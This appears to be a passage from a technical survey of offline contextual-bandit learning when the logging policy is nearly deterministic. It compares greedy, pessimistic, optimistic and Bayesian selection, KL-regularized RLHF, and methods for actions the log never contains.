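Companies and hospitals often want evidence that a new policy is better before they adopt it. In the inference-aware optimization of Bastani and colleagues, this evidence comes from a test based on the *z-score*, which is the estimated improvement over the logging policy divided by its standard error. A common rule is to accept the new policy if its z-score exceeds 1.96. The method looks for policies that offer the best trade-offs between expected improvement and expected z-score.

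For example, suppose two situations are equally common, and in both, B has an average reward of 0.55 and A has 0.40. The logging policy chooses A and B equally often in the first situation, but chooses B with probability 0.002 in the second. The test data have 1,000 records. Always choosing B would improve the average reward by 0.112, but the expected z-score is only 0.30, so this policy would pass the test about 5% of the time. Always choosing B in the first situation and following the logging policy in the second would improve the average reward by only 0.0375, but the expected z-score is 2.45, so this policy would pass about 69% of the time.

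The policy with the highest expected z-score would also increase the probability of B in the second situation, but only from 0.002 to about 0.005. Bastani and colleagues find that, in general, this policy makes larger changes where the expected gain is large and the noise is small. It assigns probabilities to actions instead of always picking one, and it moves away from the logging policy until some action's probability reaches zero in some situation. Beyond that point, increasing the expected reward lowers the expected z-score.

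More data always increase the highest achievable z-score, but they can lower the z-score of the policy with the highest expected reward. If the logging policy was very unlikely to choose that policy's actions in some situations, extra records from those situations can add more noise than evidence. Bastani and colleagues show that the policy's z-score can fall towards zero as the data grow, though only under somewhat artificial conditions.

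In their simulations, the method found policies whose improvements could pass the test in cases where ordinary policy optimization failed. However, it relies on a model to predict each action's average reward and noise. If the model overestimates B's average reward because of two lucky records, the method will still move towards B. The later test, which uses data that played no part in choosing the policy, then has to detect the mistake.

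## When does greedy selection do as well as cautious selection?

Pessimism keeps a policy from choosing rare actions that look good by luck, but it also makes the policy miss rare actions that really are good. Whether the policy does better or worse overall depends on how good the rare actions are, and a nearly deterministic log contains little information about that.

### A log in which the rare action is better

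Suppose B's true value in the running example is 0.90 instead of 0.40, with everything else unchanged. Greedy selection on plain averages then chooses B in about 78% of logs. More than half of its failures occur in logs that contain no record of B. With inverse propensity weighting, the learner chooses B in about 54% of logs.

The lower confidence bound rule from the previous section almost never chooses B. A still scores about 0.49, and B, with an average of 0.90, would need about 25 records or more to score higher. The log has only about two records of B. It would have to contain roughly 15,000 decisions before this rule chose B even half the time.

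The opposite rule is optimism, which adds the penalty to each average instead of subtracting it. Online learners often use it to encourage exploration. With a fixed log of 1,000 records, this rule chooses B every time, regardless of B's true value. The table shows the expected loss of each rule.

| Rule | Expected loss if B is worth 0.40 | Expected loss if B is worth 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | about 0 | 0.35 |
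| Greedy, on averages | 0.037 | 0.078 |
| Optimistic | 0.15 | about 0 |

Greedy selection is never the best or the worst of the three here. If these were the only two possibilities, it would have a lower expected loss than pessimism whenever the chance that B is worth 0.90 was above about 12%.

Chen and colleagues observe that the lower confidence bound works in their two-action example partly because it in effect favors the action that appears most often in the dataset. This is reasonable if a competent operator tested the alternatives before settling on A, but much less so if A became the default for an unrelated reason, such as being listed first in a catalogue.

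### Worst-case error with fixed record counts

The most direct challenge to the view that pessimism is the right rule comes from Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. (Chenjun Xiao also led the work on combination locks.) They study a single situation with $k$ actions, in which action $i$ has a fixed number of records $n_i$ and an average reward $\hat\mu_i$. The true values lie between 0 and 1, and the noise in a single reward is no worse than normal noise with standard deviation 1. The learner chooses the action with the highest

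$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, and $\alpha=0$ makes it greedy. If every action has the same number of records, the adjustment is the same for all of them, so the three rules make identical choices.

Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule, including rules outside this family, has an expected loss of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ for some set of true values, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the rarest action. The reason is the same as in the earlier case where B was worth either 0.40 or 0.70.

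They also prove an upper limit. For every $\alpha$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, where $\beta=\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$, the expected loss is at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}},$$

with a value of $\delta$ that depends on $k$ and $n_{\min}$. The proof is another version of the $2R$ argument. With high probability, every average is within $\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of the true value, and the adjustment moves each score by at most the same amount again. No score is then off by more than $2\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, so the chosen action can't be worse than the best by more than twice that.

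The upper and lower bounds differ only by constant and logarithmic factors, so greedy, pessimistic and optimistic selection are all nearly optimal by this standard.

The theorem gives only weak support for greedy selection when the log is nearly deterministic. With two actions, the upper limit falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only when the rarer action has more than about 200 records, so with two records of B the theorem guarantees nothing for any of the rules. The constants also allow large differences, such as the one between 0.35 and 0.078 in the table. The result is better read as showing that pessimism, which subtracts a penalty, doesn't improve the worst case if the best action may be the rarest one.

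*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), which studies learners that start from a log and then continue online, finds that pessimism does badly when the best action has the fewest records and every other action has a reward without noise. The learner's estimates for the other actions are then exact, but it still chooses one of them because its penalty for the best action is too large.

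### Why no rule is best on every problem

Two rules with the same worst case can still perform differently on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule for learning from a fixed log comes close to the best possible result on every problem. In online bandits, some rules do achieve this for cumulative regret, at least in the long run.

The proof uses two mirror-image problems. With 998 records of A and two of B, A is worth about 0.5 in both problems, while B is worth 0 in one and 1 in the other. Rewards have normal noise with standard deviation 1. Greedy selection chooses wrongly 24% of the time in each problem. A more cautious rule that chooses B only if its average exceeds A's by at least 1 is wrong only 1.7% of the time when B is worse, but 76% of the time when B is better.

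The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about optimal statistical tests, implies that no rule can have an error rate below 24% in both problems. Greedy selection therefore minimizes the larger of the two losses. But in each problem, a rule that favors the correct choice does far better, and the ratio of greedy selection's loss to that rule's loss grows without limit as the number of records increases. Any rule that matches the best result on one problem must do far worse than the best result on the other.

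The ratio grows partly because both losses become tiny. With 100 records of each action in this construction, greedy selection would choose the wrong action in fewer than one in a trillion logs, so it hardly matters that another rule does even better. The conflict matters in practice mainly when some action has only a few records, as is usual in a nearly deterministic log.

### The yardstick that favours pessimism

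These results are consistent with the proofs in favour of pessimism, which concern a different set of problems. Those proofs either assume that the log covers the best policy well or allow a larger loss when it doesn't. In the running example, this means judging a learner mainly on the case in which A is better. The results with fixed counts give equal weight to the case in which B is better.

Xiao and colleagues make the difference precise with a third measure. They divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when we already know which action is best. This difficulty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{a^*}}$, where $n_{a^*}$ is the number of records of the best action. The same loss therefore counts more when the log contains more records of the best action.

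With 998 records of A and two of B, the weights multiply the losses in the table's first column by about 32 and those in the second by about 1.4. The larger weighted loss is 0.49 for pessimism, 1.2 for greedy selection and 4.7 for optimism. Without the weights, the larger loss is 0.35 for pessimism, 0.078 for greedy selection and 0.15 for optimism. The weights therefore move pessimism from last place to first.

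In general, the weighted loss of selection by lower confidence bound is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for a log of $n$ records, while the weighted losses of greedy and optimistic selection can grow faster. The proof uses a log with one record of an action that is worse by 0.1 and a growing number of records of the better action. Greedy selection keeps losing about 0.046 on average, even though the value of the best action becomes easier to estimate.

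Whether this is the right criterion depends on what the learner is for. A hospital replacing an established treatment will probably care most about not doing worse than a well-documented option, while a company looking for one excellent product among many untested ones has more reason to care about overlooking it.

### More actions favour pessimism

Xiao and colleagues also compare upper limits on each rule's loss on particular problems. The pessimistic rule has a small limit if at least one good action has many records. The optimistic rule has a small limit if every action worse than some good action has many records. For the greedy rule to have a small limit, a good action and every action worse than it must have many records.

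The pessimistic condition is usually the easiest to meet when there are many actions. Suppose the log has unlimited records of $m$ actions, chosen at random from $k$, and one record of each of the others. Pessimism then has a better upper limit than either alternative unless the $m$ well-recorded actions are exactly the $m$ worst. The chance of that is 1 in 252 when five of ten actions are well recorded, and 1 in 2 when one of two is.

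Because upper limits can be misleading, the researchers also ran simulations. In the main set, they ran each rule 500 times per setting on 100 actions with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pessimistic rule did best when either the best or the tenth-best action made up 30% of the log and the other 99 shared the rest equally. The optimistic rule did best when the best action, or the ten best, almost never appeared in the log and the others appeared equally often. Greedy selection didn't do best in any of the four settings.

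With only two actions, pessimism and optimism were each the best rule on half of the problems. In tests with more actions, a random half or quarter of the actions had 100 records each. The share of problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

That share depends on how the researchers generated the problems. They chose which actions to record well without regard to quality, so when there were many actions, at least one well-recorded action was almost certain to be good. The case for pessimism is even stronger if an operator records mostly good actions. But a system that has mostly run a poor default and rarely tried the few better alternatives resembles the settings in which optimism did better.

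### Choosing by the posterior mean

If we know something about rare actions in general, we can use that knowledge directly instead of applying a penalty. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is a probability distribution over an action's possible values before we see its results. Combining the prior with the log gives the *posterior*, whose average is the *posterior mean*.

The doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) shows that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean minimizes *Bayes suboptimality*. This is the expected value of $V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)$ over both the problems the prior could generate and the logs each problem could produce.

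Once the log is fixed, each action's expected reward is by definition its posterior mean, so no policy can have a higher expected reward than one that takes the action with the highest posterior mean in every situation. This holds for every log, so it also holds on average over logs. The value of the best policy, $V(\pi^*)$, doesn't depend on what the learner does, so maximizing expected reward is the same as minimizing Bayes suboptimality. A pessimistic policy therefore can't have lower Bayes suboptimality than the greedy policy.

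The winner's curse also disappears. If the prior is correct, an action's true value equals its posterior mean on average, given the log. The learner chooses an action using only the log, so this also holds for the action it chooses.

For example, suppose the prior for B has a mean of 0.40 and is worth ten records, as if the learner had already seen four successes and six failures. After $s$ successes in $N$ logged tries, B's posterior mean is

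$$\frac{4+s}{10+N}.$$

One success out of one gives 0.45 instead of 1. Two out of two give 0.50 and three out of three give 0.54, which is still below A's 0.55. B overtakes A only after a fourth straight success, at 0.57. This pull towards the prior mean is called *shrinkage*. It has almost no effect on A, whose 998 records outweigh any prior worth ten. When B's true value is 0.40, shrinkage reduces the error rate from about 25% to about 0.6%. (A's average is sometimes low enough for three successes to be enough.)

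The next table compares average losses over many problems, assuming A's value is known. In the middle column, B's true value is drawn from this prior, so B is better than A in about 17% of problems. In the last column, B's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the learner uses that distribution as its prior.

| Rule | B usually worse than A | B equally likely to have any value |
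|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| Highest posterior mean | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.013 | 0.101 |

When rare actions are usually worse, greedy selection on raw averages does badly. Choosing by posterior mean avoids this problem, but it beats choosing by lower confidence bound by less than 0.001, because with so few records of B both rules nearly always keep A. When B could have any value, choosing by raw average and choosing by posterior mean nearly always select the same action. Greedy selection on raw averages is then close to the best possible rule, and choosing by lower confidence bound loses more than twice as much as it does.

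Aouali also proves a limit on the Bayes suboptimality of this kind of greedy selection in a model with linear rewards and normal noise. If the logging policy ignores the situation, the limit is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{n\rho+1}\right]}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $K$ the number of actions and $\rho$ the propensity of the best action. Apart from the number of actions, only the coverage of the best action matters, as in the guarantees for pessimism. The prior does the work that the penalty does there, by preventing actions with few records from having extreme estimates.

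In a simulation in the thesis, on problems with ten features and up to 1,000 actions, greedy selection did better than cautious selection on average over problems drawn from the prior. This is a limited test, since the theorem already implies the result and the logging policy in the basic set-up chooses uniformly. The cautious method also used a large penalty, at least 3.2 times the posterior standard deviation of each estimate, and a smaller penalty might have brought it much closer to greedy selection.

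### Other Bayesian goals and wrong priors

Not every Bayesian criterion favours greedy selection. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, contrasts Bayes suboptimality with a measure from Hong and colleagues (2023). Hong and colleagues look at the loss over the problems that remain plausible given a fixed log, and they use pessimism.

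*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues against that choice, calling the reliance on lower confidence bounds inherently flawed in this setting. It proposes choosing actions by directly minimizing an upper bound on the Bayesian regret. A lower confidence bound protects against low rewards, but not always against regret. For example, keeping A guarantees a reward of about 0.55, but the learner would give up 0.35 if B turned out to be worth 0.90.

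The more serious weakness of the Bayesian argument is that it requires a correct prior. Suppose the learner uses the prior with mean 0.40, but B's true value is 0.90. Under that prior, a value of 0.90 or more would occur only about once in 16,000 problems. The learner finds B in about 12% of logs, while a learner that uses raw averages finds it in 78%.

A prior that is too high does even more damage when B is bad. If the prior has a mean of 0.70 and the weight of ten records, B starts ahead of A, so a learner with no record of B will choose it. B falls behind only after three straight failures. If B's true value is 0.40, this learner chooses it in about 94% of logs, compared with 25% for a learner that uses raw averages.

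Aouali tested wrong priors by adding increasing amounts of error to the prior's means and covariances. The method's performance fell, and errors in the means mattered more than errors in the covariances, but it still did better than the strongest competing method, especially with many actions. That competitor was another Bayesian method without a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether greedy selection would still beat pessimism under a wrong prior. Aouali notes that there is no formal guarantee for this case.

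Analysts can sometimes base the prior on past experiments instead of guessing. A company that has tested hundreds of new versions against its default knows how often they were better and by how much. If the actions in the current log resemble those versions, the past results are a reasonable prior. The argument is weakest for a new kind of action with no comparable history.

### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

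Greedy selection can also do well because the objective limits how far the learner can move. This happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train language models. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the learner adjusts the model to produce the kind of answers they prefer. The prompt is the situation and the answer is the action.

The usual objective includes a penalty for departing from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The learner maximizes

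$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mu(x,a)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how different the two policies are, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Unlike the penalties in the previous section, this one doesn't depend on how many records an action has. The policy that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,\mu(x,a)}.$$

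*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple consequence of this formula. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for any answer is between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times the reference probability. The same bounds hold for the policy computed from any reward estimates in that range, however wrong. "Greedy" here means putting the point estimates into the formula without a confidence adjustment. The resulting policy still chooses at random among answers, instead of always choosing the one with the highest estimate.

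Suppose that in the running example the reference policy is the logging policy and both records of B are successes. B's estimate is then 1, while A's is 0.55. The table shows how often the learned policy would choose B.

| $\eta$ | Limit on the probability ratio, $e^\eta$ | Learned probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 15% |
| 20 | 485 million | 94% |

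With $\eta=1$, the lucky results barely change the policy. With $\eta=20$, the penalty is so weak that the learner does almost the same as ordinary greedy selection.

Greedy selection normally requires a log that covers every policy the learner might produce. With the penalty, any log that covers the reference policy does this, because each candidate's coverage coefficient is at most $e^\eta$ times that of the reference policy. In the running example with $\eta=1$, the coefficient is at most 2.7, compared with 500 for "always choose B".

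The penalty also reduces the loss caused by small errors. Wu and colleagues show that the loss, measured on the penalized objective, is at most $\eta$ times an average of the squared errors in the estimates, so halving the errors cuts this bound by a factor of four. As a result, the number of records needed for a loss below $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$, rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$ as in ordinary offline learning. Earlier work reached this rate with pessimism, but greedy sampling reaches it without confidence bounds, which often take a lot of computation for large models.

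The cost is an exponential dependence on $\eta$. In the standard model of preferences, which assigns each answer a hidden reward, the required number of comparisons is

$$6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,\frac{C\,\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the coverage coefficient for pairs of answers from the reference policy and $N$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The factor in front is about 120 for $\eta=1$ and 1.8 million for $\eta=5$. Wu and colleagues also prove a result for preferences that no hidden reward can explain, such as a group of people preferring answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The factor is then about 95,000 even for $\eta=1$.

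Pessimism can avoid this exponential factor. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) contrasts the greedy guarantee, which contains $\eta e^\eta$, with a pessimistic one that is proportional to $\eta$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes the same trade-off, stating that without pessimism, the fast rate requires either all-policy coverage or an exponential factor. Nobody has shown that greedy sampling needs so many records, and Wu and colleagues list the question as open. Pessimism therefore has better proven guarantees when the penalty is weak, but it may not perform better in practice.

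Wu and colleagues tested only online learning, so their experiments don't settle when greedy selection does as well as cautious selection on offline data. With six actions and $\eta=1$, greedy sampling performed similarly to optimistic methods, with slightly higher cumulative regret.

The guarantee is also only relative to the best policy under the penalized objective, which can earn much less than the best policy overall. If B were worth 0.90, the best penalized policy would choose B only about 0.3% of the time when $\eta=1$ and earn an average reward of about 0.551, compared with 0.90 for always choosing B. Greedy sampling is safe in this setting because the penalty already keeps it close to the reference policy. Like pessimism, it therefore rarely chooses actions that are rare in the data, even when one is much better.

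## What can be done about actions the log almost never or never contains?

A penalty for uncertainty keeps a learner away from actions with few records, but it can't identify which of those actions are good. Identifying them requires either new data or an assumption that lets the learner estimate their value from other records.

### When the propensity is exactly zero

Suppose the logging policy in the running example had always chosen A. The log would then contain only results for A, and the probability of any particular log would be the same whether B's true value was 0, 0.40 or 1. No calculation based on the log alone could tell these cases apart, so statisticians say that B's value is *not identified*. A longer log would not determine B's value, although it eventually would if B's propensity were 0.002 instead of zero.

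We can still use the log to estimate part of the value of a policy that chooses B only sometimes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a part that can be estimated from the log and a part from actions the logging policy never takes. For example, a policy might choose A in nine of ten equally common situations and B in the other. The nine situations contribute $0.9\times0.55=0.495$. The tenth contributes between 0 and 0.1, because B's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy is worth between 0.495 and 0.595. Always choosing A is worth 0.55, so we can't determine from the log which policy is better. These limits are a version of the Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski. A longer log makes the estimates of both limits more precise, but the gap between the limits stays at 0.1.

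The inverse propensity estimator hides this gap because it gives an action with no records a value of zero. The learner therefore always keeps A when rewards are 0 or 1, but always picks B, which has no records, when they are −1 or 0.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, define a policy's *support divergence* as the share of decisions in which it would choose an unlogged action. This is 0.1 for the ten-situation policy. They prove that for any class of policies that includes the logging policy, greedy selection with this estimator can lose the full range of rewards multiplied by the largest support divergence in the class, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the case where every logged action earns the lowest possible reward and every unlogged action earns the highest. Clipping and variance penalties don't help, because the error is a bias.

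### Narrowing the range

Khan and colleagues get tighter limits on an action's expected reward by assuming that it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between situations. Suppose a hospital gives a drug only to patients up to age 70, and the drug's success rate at 70 is 0.60. If the rate can change by at most 0.01 per year of age, it must be between 0.55 and 0.65 at 75, and between 0.40 and 0.80 at 90.

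Each treated patient sets such limits for each untreated one, and the analyst keeps the tightest. Untreated patients add nothing to each other's limits, because the distance to a treated patient by way of another untreated one is never shorter than the direct distance. A simple formula can therefore replace what would otherwise be a large optimization. In two partly simulated examples, the limits were valid and tighter than those without the smoothness assumption.

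However, we can't use the log to confirm the value of $L$ above age 70, where the drug might suddenly become dangerous. Khan and colleagues suggest varying $L$ to see how much the conclusions depend on it.

A learner can also use such limits to choose a policy. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) does this for pre-trial risk assessment, where the existing rule is deterministic. Its method picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome that the data and assumptions allow. This is a form of pessimism in which some of the uncertainty does not shrink as data accumulate. In the running example, B's worst case is always 0, so the learner keeps A however long the log is.

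### Restricting actions, filling in rewards or restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of learning from a log with missing support.

*Restricting the actions* means banning every action that the logging policy never takes in a given situation. The learner sets the probabilities of those actions to zero and rescales the others, which makes inverse propensity estimates unbiased again. This works if the log covers a good action in every situation. If the best action is missing, the learner can never choose it, even if the log has many results for similar actions in similar situations. The new system also has to work out which actions the logging policy could have taken for each new visitor. After several rounds of learning, this can mean running all the earlier policies.

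*Extrapolating the rewards* means filling in a value for each missing action. The cautious version uses the lowest possible reward. Another version uses a regression model trained on the logged actions, and doubly robust estimation does this automatically. In the ten-situation example, if the model predicts 0.60 for B, the policy's estimated value is 0.555, so the learner would prefer it to always choosing A. If B is really worth 0.40, the policy is worth only 0.535. The method assumes the model is accurate for unlogged actions, which the log can't be used to check.

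*Restricting the policies* means allowing unlogged actions but limiting how often a policy can take them. The learner considers only policies whose support divergence, the average probability they give to unlogged actions, is at most a limit $\kappa$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.05, unlogged actions can contribute at most 0.05 to a policy's value. The method assumes that some good policy takes mostly logged actions.

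The learner can estimate the support divergence $D(\pi)$ from the weights $w_i$, because for any policy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\right]+D(\pi)=1.$$

In the ten-situation example, records from nine situations have weight 1 and those from the tenth have weight 0, so the average weight is about 0.9 and the divergence about 0.1. In practice, the learner adds a tuned constant to every reward, which favours policies with a high average weight.

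Very small positive propensities make this estimate unreliable. By Sachdeva and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 7.4 million records if the smallest positive propensity is 0.01, and about 184 million if it is 0.002. These are worst-case figures, but they show that the method suits logs with zero propensities better than logs with very small ones.

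The experiments avoided this problem by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. They used credit-card records and CIFAR10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, with the labels as actions. Plain inverse propensity weighting got worse as more actions went missing, and did especially badly with rewards between −1 and 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly and benefited least from more data. Restricting the policies and doubly robust estimation did well on both datasets. When the researchers removed some of the reward model's inputs, doubly robust estimation got much worse, but restricting the policies was unaffected because it uses no reward model.

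Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the policies. On the photographs, this method's accuracy was 88.4% when 43% of the actions were unsupported and 84.7% when 81% were. Accuracy probably fell so little because a label that was missing for one photograph was available for similar ones. The running example has only one situation, so there are no similar ones to learn from.

### People on either side of a cutoff

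A deterministic rule can treat similar people differently. If a company sends a coupon to everyone whose score is at least 50, customers scoring 49.9 and 50.1 are almost alike, but only the second gets the coupon. Comparing outcomes for people near the cutoff can therefore replace some of the missing randomness. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend the idea to rules with many inputs and several actions. For each person, they average the logging policy's probability of choosing each action over inputs close to that person's own. As the range of inputs shrinks, this average approaches an *approximate propensity score*. On a smooth boundary between two actions, the score is normally 0.5 for each of the two. Away from any boundary, it equals the actual propensity.

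The method keeps the records of people for whom both actions are possible nearby. It then uses a regression to estimate $\beta_a$, the difference in reward between action $a$ and a baseline action. The estimated value of a new policy is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(r_i+\sum_a\hat\beta_a\big[\pi(a\mid x_i)-\pi_0(a\mid x_i)\big]\Big).$$

For example, if a coupon raises the chance of a purchase by 0.10 and the new policy sends coupons to 5% more customers, the estimated value rises by 0.005.

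This formula assumes that the difference in reward is the same for everyone. If it isn't, the estimate describes only people near the boundary. We can still use it to evaluate a small change to the cutoff, but not a policy that changes everyone's treatment.

In a simulation with five actions, 50,000 records and a fully deterministic logging policy, the method's typical error was about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a regression with the wrong functional form. In a second simulation, 1% of people received random actions, and the method's error was about 0.112, barely better than the 0.118 from using those people alone. The difference in reward was the same for everyone in both simulations, so they don't test the main assumption.

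Narita and colleagues also applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to the 80% of eligible new customers with the highest predicted effects. Customers who were offered a coupon spent less on average than those who weren't, apparently because the rule favoured people who were unlikely to buy. Near the cutoff, however, the offer raised spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the overall average, depending on the size of the neighbourhood. Each extra dollar of coupon costs brought in an estimated \$80 to \$134 in purchases. Mercari earns 10% of each purchase, so it needed only \$10 in purchases per dollar of coupon costs to break even.

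The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. In the smallest neighbourhood, the estimate was \$80 with a standard error of \$130. Larger neighbourhoods gave more precise estimates but included customers further from the cutoff, who may be less comparable. The results give some support for lowering the cutoff slightly, but they can't show what would happen to customers far below it.

### Borrowing from other groups

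When groups have different cutoffs, the log can contain both actions for people with the same score. If one region gives a scholarship to students who score at least 60 and another requires 70, students scoring 65 receive it only in the first region. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) uses such differences to bound the value of new cutoffs, under a smoothness assumption across groups.

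In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) pool whole logs from different places, such as hospitals or countries. If one hospital never uses treatment B but similar hospitals do, their records can supply the missing data. For each kind of patient who would receive B under the new policy, at least one hospital in the group must have a positive probability of using it.

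The method divides the expected reward into an effect that similar hospitals share and an effect specific to each hospital. It estimates the shared effect from weighted records of the whole group and the rest with a regression. Bias remains if the regression's errors at the target hospital differ from its errors at the others. In experiments on recommendation data, the method did best relative to other methods when the target log was small and many actions were new. But if B works unusually badly at one hospital for a reason that affects only B, the method can't detect this from that hospital's own log.

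### Random clicks in rankings

A ranking system that always displays items in the same order still gets varied results, because users don't always click the same item. Tanaka and colleagues use this variation in a setting where users first click an item and then may generate a reward, such as a purchase. They weight each reward by how much more likely the user would be to click that item under the new policy:

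$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\frac{p(x_i,a,\pi)}{p(x_i,a,\pi_0)}\,c_i(a)\,r_i(a).$$

Here $p(x,a,\pi)$ is the probability that the user clicks item $a$ under policy $\pi$, $c_i(a)$ is 1 if the user clicked it and 0 otherwise, and $r_i(a)$ is the reward after a click. In the toy example with three items, users click the third item 20% of the time in the only logged ordering and would click it 48% of the time under the new policy, so its rewards get a weight of 2.4.

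If the click probabilities are correct, the estimator is unbiased under two conditions. First, any item that users might click under the new policy must have some chance of a click under the old one. Second, the expected reward after a click must depend only on the user and the item, not on what else the system displayed.

The method's weak point is that the analyst has to predict how often users would click under the new orderings, which the system has never shown them. It therefore relies partly on extrapolated clicks to avoid extrapolating rewards. The errors cancel if the model overestimates both click probabilities in the ratio by the same factor.

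In simulations with six items in six positions, the method had much less bias than ordinary weighting, even when a neural network estimated the click probabilities. Every item appeared in every ranking, which made the first condition easy to meet. Tanaka and colleagues also tested a harder case based on data from the video app Kuaishou, with ten items, six positions and two deterministic policies. Some bias remained because the new policy could show items the old one never showed, but the overall error was lower than with the other methods. The approach wouldn't help in the running example, where the system shows only one item at a time.

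### Similar phrases in translation

Commercial translation systems usually show only their highest-probability translation. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested whether a system could still learn from ratings of those translations. They started with systems trained on other kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates, and adapted them to talks and news articles. They simulated the ratings by measuring each translation's similarity to a human reference.

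BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 based on the words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation. On German-to-English talks, the original system scored 22.8 BLEU. The best method for deterministic logs added 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for a log of randomly sampled translations and 2.8 for training on the human references. On French-to-English news, learning from the deterministic log added 1.1 points out of a possible 2.8.

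Lawrence and colleagues suggest that variation in the source sentences substitutes for random exploration. The same phrase appears in many sentences, and the system translates it differently depending on the surrounding words, so the log may contain several translations of a phrase even with only one translation of each sentence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect.

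The simplest learning objective for such a log is the average of each reward multiplied by the new policy's probability of producing the logged translation:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\pi(a_i\mid x_i).$$

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that this objective has a *degenerate* solution, meaning one that scores well without solving the problem. If all rewards are positive, the learner can maximize the objective by giving every logged translation a probability of 1. For example, suppose the logged translations of two sentences have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Copying both gives a score of 0.5, while copying only the good one gives 0.45, so the learner copies the bad translation too.

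Self-normalization fixes this by dividing by the sum of the probabilities. Copying both translations now scores 0.5, and avoiding the bad one scores 0.9. But the new objective also has a degenerate solution. If a third translation has a reward of 0.8, the learner gets the highest score by avoiding that one too, even if it gives only a tiny probability to the translation with a reward of 0.9. The objective also doesn't control what replaces the avoided translations, so the replacements could be worse.

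A reward model reduces this problem by estimating a reward for every possible translation, including those not in the log. The best results above relied on such a model, although its predictions for individual sentences in the talks were off by 15 BLEU points on average. The learner still has to extrapolate, but it can draw on many related phrases.

### The cost of trying B more often

The most direct remedy is to collect more records of the rare action. An action with propensity $e$ appears 25 times on average in $25/e$ decisions. If B's success rate is 0.15 lower than A's, each trial of B yields 0.15 fewer successes on average than a trial of A. The table shows three exploration rates for the running example.

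| Propensity of B | Decisions for 25 records of B | Successes lost per 1,000 decisions | Total successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 12,500 | 0.3 | 3.75 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The total loss is the same in every row because it depends only on how many times the system tries B. With a higher propensity, the system gets the information sooner but takes the loss over a shorter period. If B's true success rate is 0.90, the same 25 trials gain 8.75 successes.

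With 25 records of B, greedy selection on plain averages would still choose B wrongly in about 7% of logs, compared with 25% with two records. Reducing this to 1% takes about 60 records and loses about nine successes. Wrongly switching every decision to B would lose as many in 60 decisions, so exploration loses relatively little if the system will make many more decisions. But the loss grows with the number of actions and situations. Trying 20 actions like B 25 times each loses 75 successes. In a hospital, a lost success might be a death, which can rule out exploration altogether.

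### Designing the logging policy

Adding uniform exploration to the existing policy is simple but often inefficient. Zhu and Kveton show that it yields less information than other equally safe logging policies. Their alternative uses water-filling, which raises the lowest probabilities first instead of further exploring actions the system already takes often.

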